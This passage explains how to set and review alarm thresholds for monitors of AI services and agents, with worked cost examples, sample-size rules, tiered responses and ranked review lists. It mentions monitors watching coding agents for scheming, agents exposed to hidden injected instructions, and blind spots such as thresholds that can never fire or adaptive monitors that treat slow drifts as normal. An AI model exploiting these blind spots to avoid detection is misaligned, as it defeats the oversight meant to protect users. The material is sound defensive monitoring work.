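In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's engineers chose cutoffs by weighted error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that look harmful. With 100 harmful conversations among 10 million, one miss raises the miss rate by 1 percentage point, while one false alarm on an ordinary prompt raises that false-alarm rate by about 0.00001 percentage points. Each miss would therefore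 count as much as about 10,000 such false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate has ten times the weight.

Aiming for a very low miss rate can cause many more false alarms. When *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) tightened the target for missed fires in images from 5% to 1%, false alarms rose from 1.2–3.0% to 6.7–21.9%. Some of the hardest images showed only a distant fire or a thin plume of smoke, so the cutoff had to fall almost to zero to catch them.

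The same rule can set the threshold for the daily total. Suppose checking an alarm costs $200 and missing a day of an attack costs $10,000. The operator should raise an alarm when the probability of an attack is above 2%. If attacks occur on 1% of days and add 80 flags to the day's count, the probability passes 2% once that count is about twice as likely on an attack day as on a normal one. If daily counts vary as much as they did in the earlier launches, this happens at about 145 flags.

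| Alert threshold | False alarms in 1,000 days | Attack days missed, out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 93 | 0.1 | about $20,000 |
| 145 | 30 | 0.7 | about $13,000 |
| 180 | 1 | 5.3 | about $53,000 |

The threshold of 180 almost eliminates false alarms, but it is the most expensive of the three because it misses more than half the attack days. An operator who corrects for a calm baseline only by raising the threshold can easily set it too high.

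The frequency of attacks is a guess, because 28 quiet days are consistent with attacks on anywhere from zero to about 10% of days. The best threshold would be about 130 flags if attacks came on 10% of days and about 160 if they came on 0.1%, so a hundredfold change in the guess moves the threshold by only about 30 flags.

The operator should also avoid testing this threshold on the calm days, because they would overstate how often it catches attacks. If a day's count varied only by chance, as in the first month, a threshold of 145 would catch an attack that adds 80 flags 99.5% of the time. With the wider spread, it would catch the same attack 93% of the time.

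### When the data can't support a threshold

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a paper from October, argues that a monitor should sometimes decline to set a threshold. The minimum amount of data follows from the formula behind the rule of three. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest of m independent harmless values, being 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most α requires

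m ≥ ln 0.05/ln(1 − α)

This gives 59 values for a 5% false-alarm rate and 29 for a 10% rate, so the 28-day example is one day short of supporting even a 10% rate without an assumption about the distribution.

Gao applied the rule to monitors that read a model's internal activity, using four test datasets. In one dataset, an AI agent carried out tasks in business software, and Gao had only 23 independent harmless values for calibration. The monitor ranked failures above successes fairly well, but Gao's procedure set no threshold. Gao reports this as a refusal rather than a false-alarm rate of zero, even though a monitor without a threshold never raises a false alarm.

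Some methods have the same problem, but it is hidden. *RankShift* (2026), for example, ranks each new value against the calibration values, so with 28 days of calibration values, no p-value can be below 1/29, or 3.4%. If the operator asks for a 1% false-alarm rate, no count can set off an alarm, however high.

Enough data does not guarantee a good threshold. In another of Gao's tests, an agent read text containing hidden malicious instructions. Gao used 100 harmless calibration cases to set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, but two monitors had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on 75 new cases. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been only about 0.2%. Another method of reading the same model's activity ranked individual attempts very well, but caught none of the 38 harmful cases when the false-alarm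 limit was set to 5%.

Gao also warns that the false-alarm rate depends on what counts as one case. If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per check and makes ten independent checks during a task, 40% of harmless tasks will set off an alarm. Likewise, hourly checks with a 1% false-alarm rate will produce at least one false alarm on 21% of days.

A provider that declines to set a threshold on its daily total still has to monitor the service. It can rely on the limits that need no baseline, and use 145 as a provisional trigger without claiming to know its false-alarm rate. Gao's four tests don't show how often a provider should decline to set a threshold, because they are not a random sample of monitors.

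### Tiers, expiry dates and overloaded reviewers

Different thresholds can lead to different responses, which makes a false alarm at the lowest level cheap.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 145 flags in a day | A reviewer reads ten randomly chosen flags the next working day |
| More than 180 flags in a day | The on-call team reads a larger sample the same day |
| One confirmed case from the list of severe events | An immediate investigation |

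A first check for a large attack needs only ten randomly chosen flags. If an attack caused 80 of 180 flags, the chance that none of those 80 would be among the ten is below 0.3%.

OpenAI monitors its own coding agents and grades alerts by severity, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. In five months and tens of millions of agent runs, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate internal tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The tests give some evidence that the moderate level works, but the absence of top-level alerts could mean that nothing so serious happened or that the monitor missed it.

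A provisional threshold should expire on a set date, such as eight weeks after launch, or earlier if the provider changes the classifier. If the assumptions behind 145 are right, about 1.7 false alarms should occur in eight weeks. The chance of five or more is only 3%, so that many would suggest that the assumed spread is still too small. Having no alarms would mean little, since the chance of that is 17%. If nobody reviews the threshold by the expiry date, it should drop back to 130, because the extra alarms will remind someone to do it.

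Software that adjusts the threshold to keep the number of alarms constant cannot replace this review. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that such a monitor comes to treat slow faults as normal, as a rolling baseline does, while its alarm rate stays exactly on target. If the monitor must tolerate every drift up to a certain speed, its chance of detecting a fault that drifts up to twice as fast may be no higher than its false-alarm rate.

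If alarms exceed what reviewers can handle, the provider should first make the overload visible. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a system that sent 68.5% of traffic to human reviewers. Depending on how the evaluation counted the referred cases, the system's false-alarm rate was 11.7% or 1.5%, and its detection rate was 95% or 0.8%. Neither rate measures the reviewers' workload, so the paper recommends also publishing the share of cases referred to them.

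Too many alarms can also be evidence that the baseline model is poor. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes how to calculate thresholds in advance so that the number of alerts stays manageable. If the number can't be controlled this way, according to the paper, the model of normal traffic fits the data poorly. Raising the threshold at that point doesn't fix the model.

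Until the provider fixes the cause, reviewers have to choose which cases to read. In the example with 10 million conversations, five reviewers who each read 50 flags a day would cover 250 of about 10,090. If they chose those 250 at random, they would see about two of the 90 harmful conversations. They would probably find more by starting with the highest scores, but the provider would learn nothing about the rest. Reviewers could therefore spend most of their time on the highest scores and some on a random sample of the other flags and the below-threshold samples described earlier.

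### Ranking instead of alerting

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University replaced alerts with a ranked list. It monitors US public-health data, such as cases and hospital admissions, for outbreaks and reporting errors, and has to check up to five million data points a day. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that thresholds based on a rolling window had produced tens of thousands of alerts daily. The reviewers gave up on the alerts and searched the data by hand, guided partly by the news.

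The number of alerts was one problem. Reviewers also couldn't tell whether the alerts they checked were uninteresting because the day was calm or because the thresholds were wrong. A provider whose first month was calm has the same difficulty.

The new system scores each data point by how far it departs from expectation and shows the highest scores first. Reviewers stop when the results no longer seem worth their time. Joshi and colleagues evaluated the system for three months, using measures they had registered in advance. Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as before, with up to 49 events in a session compared with one or two previously. They made no later corrections, whereas an earlier version of the ranking had needed at least three over a similar period.

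The 54-fold gain is a comparison with searching by hand, not with well-set thresholds. The finished system was about five times as fast as a bare ranked list, so better filters, maps and record-keeping explain part of the improvement. The study had only three reviewers and no parallel group using alerts, and Joshi and colleagues did not measure how many important events the reviewers missed.

For an AI provider, the main advantage of ranking is that a calm baseline can't flood reviewers with alarms. If every count doubles, the list keeps roughly the same order and the workload doesn't change. But a metric that had an unusually quiet first month can still distort the order, because dividing by its small standard deviation will put it near the top of the list day after day, ahead of metrics with real problems.

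A ranked list also can't alert reviewers when they need to look. It has a top entry every day, even when there is no harm, and an attack at night stays unread until a reviewer opens the list. If reviewers always read the same number of cases, the list hides a rise in harm, just as U.S. Bank's alert quota did.

Fixed thresholds are therefore better for severe events and for sudden jumps in the daily total, where someone has to act quickly. Ranking suits the many smaller signals that no team could review in full. Reviewers should record how far down the list they still find harmful cases, because finding them further down over time is a warning sign. A run of 20 harmless cases is weak evidence that little harm remains. Even if the next cases are no more likely to be harmful than those 20, up to 14% of them could be harmful. Lowering that figure to 0.83%, the rate at which a review stops being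 worthwhile, would take about 360 harmless cases in a row.
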